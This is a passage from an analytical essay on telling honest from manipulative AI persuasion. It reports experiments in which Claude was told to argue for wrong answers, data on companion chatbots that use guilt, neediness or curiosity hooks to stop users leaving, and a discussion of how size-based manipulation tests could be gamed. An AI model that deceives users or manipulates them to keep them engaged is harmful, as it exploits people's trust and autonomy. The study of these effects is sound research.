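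People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6 per cent of the time when it was correct and 45.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The gap between these compliance rates overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because the rates include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. People working alone got 70.2 per cent of answers right, so most of them needed no persuading towards the correct one.

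| Persuader and aim | Accuracy | Change from working alone | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, correct answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points | 0.057 bits |
| Claude, wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points | 0.073 bits |
| Human, correct answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points | 0.022 bits |
| Human, wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points | 0.020 bits |

The last column treats "right" and "wrong" as the two actions and pools all the questions. Truth and deception produced shifts of the same size when humans were the persuaders, but deception produced the larger shift when Claude was. Accuracy does not exactly match compliance, because some questions asked for forecasts, and on those Claude treated its own best guess as the correct answer.

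The high starting point also affects this comparison, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because accuracy could rise by only 30 points but could fall by 70. Compared with people answering alone, Claude's truthful arguments reduced errors by about two-fifths, while its deceptive arguments reduced correct answers by only about a fifth. Measured as a share of the possible change, the truthful arguments were more persuasive, so the result depends on how one measures the shift.

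The difference between honest and manipulative persuasion was clearer over repeated questions. When Claude argued for wrong answers, compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or roughly 14 points between the first and the last. When it argued for correct answers, compliance did not fall significantly. Among people who stuck to the right answer with at least 80 per cent confidence while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance fell from 72.6 per cent before the experience to 60.5 per cent afterwards. Human persuaders did not lose trust in a similar way, and it is not clear why.

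The listeners' prior knowledge therefore helped to separate truth from deception. Someone who is sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia can catch a persuader in a lie and trust the next answer less. The driver has no comparable way to check the man's honesty, because she cannot see the deck and may never meet him again. So a test that relies on listeners' resistance will work best on the people who are hardest to deceive.

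In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deception lowered it by 17.5. The new questions included several real conspiracies, such as tobacco companies hiding evidence that smoking kills. A measure that treated every move towards a conspiracy theory as a sign of deception would have mislabelled truthful persuasion on these questions as deceptive.

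### Goodbyes and court dates

Companies also use emotional pressure outside the laboratory. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six apps that offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of support. On each app, they had a language model play the user in 200 short chats and say goodbye at the end of each. In five of the apps, between 13.5 and 59 per cent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, averaging 37.4 per cent. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted that the user would miss something. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

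To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 Americans talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies, chosen at random. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds in the chat | Readers' intention to quit (0–100) |
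|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

The second and third replies are the closest to a matched pair in any of these experiments. They kept people for almost exactly the same time and drew almost the same number of messages, but readers' intention to quit differed by 22 points. Both replies count as manipulative in this study, so the pair compares a worse case of manipulation with a milder one and includes no helper. Intending to leave an app is also not a moral judgement, though it probably reflects one here.

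The reply hinting that there was one more thing to say had by far the largest effect on behaviour. Readers noticed that it was more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it made them no keener to quit. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would therefore choose this reply and see no problem with it.

People did not always stay for the reasons the replies seemed designed to exploit. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept anyone in the conversation. Curiosity kept people there after the hint, and anger led people to send more messages after manipulative replies in general. Of the people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One person asked whether the chatbot was threatening them after it pretended to grab their arm, though it had no way to grab anyone.

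Plain reminders contrast with these replies. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) ran a trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. About half received text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date. The messages mentioned the consequences of missing court only briefly, and clients could opt out. Judges issued warrants for missing the first court date against 12.1 per cent of clients without reminders and 9.7 per cent of those with them. The share who went to jail over a missed date was 6.2 per cent without reminders and 4.8 per cent with them.

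The sizes of the two effects don't show whether manipulation is more powerful than honest help. The hint multiplied messages about fifteenfold and the reminders cut warrants by only a fifth, but the studies involved different people, who were deciding whether to do different things, for very different stakes. Most of the clients would have gone to court anyway, so a reminder could change the behaviour of only a few, whereas sending a chatbot another message takes almost no effort.

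To compare honest and manipulative persuasion fairly, researchers would send the plain reminder to some clients and a guilt-inducing message or a false deadline to others, then count how many in each group came to court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest testing messages that emphasise the consequences more, which would be a step towards this comparison. Even when such a message is truthful, it matters who controls the outcome. The public defender's office can warn a client that a judge may order an arrest, but the same words from the judge would be closer to a threat, although probably a justified one.

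### Whether unequal shifts could serve as a test

Honest and manipulative persuasion sometimes produce different shifts, but the difference varies between experiments, so a pattern learned from one may misclassify cases in another. People who talked to the more manipulative version of Gemini were more likely to strengthen their views on finance and health. In the first conspiracy study, the more truthful model produced more of the very large changes. A rule that treated large shifts as a sign of manipulation would do slightly better than chance on the supplements, but would misidentify the more truthful model in the conspiracy study as the manipulative one.

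The pattern can reverse between models with the same instructions. In Study 4 of the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points and lowered it by 17, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 and lowered it by 25. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14 points when instructed to raise it, because it usually argued against the theory or refused. A rule based on any one of these models would have failed on another, and companies have since released newer models.

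Even where the averages differ, individual cases overlap heavily. If both sets of instructions are equally common, a researcher who knows only whether one person changed sides about a supplement will guess the model's instructions wrongly at least 43 per cent of the time. In the first conspiracy study, the two distributions of belief change differed by at most 12 percentage points, so guesses based on the best cut-off would be wrong 44 per cent of the time. Watching hundreds of people talk to the same model would reduce these errors, but only if the researcher already knew what pattern to expect from an honest speaker on that subject.

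The corrections and the repeated quiz questions look more promising because they depend on something closer to the moral difference between honest and manipulative persuasion. People changed their minds when they learned that a speaker had lied, and they trusted Claude less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. Either can serve as a test only if the researcher, another model or the listener knows the truth.

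Any test based on the size of a behaviour change would also give speakers a reason to keep the changes they cause small. If a regulator investigated only the replies that kept people in the conversation longest, a companion app could stop hinting that it had one more thing to say and instead tell users that it exists only for them. The second reply kept people in the conversation for less than half as long as the first, and readers liked it far less.
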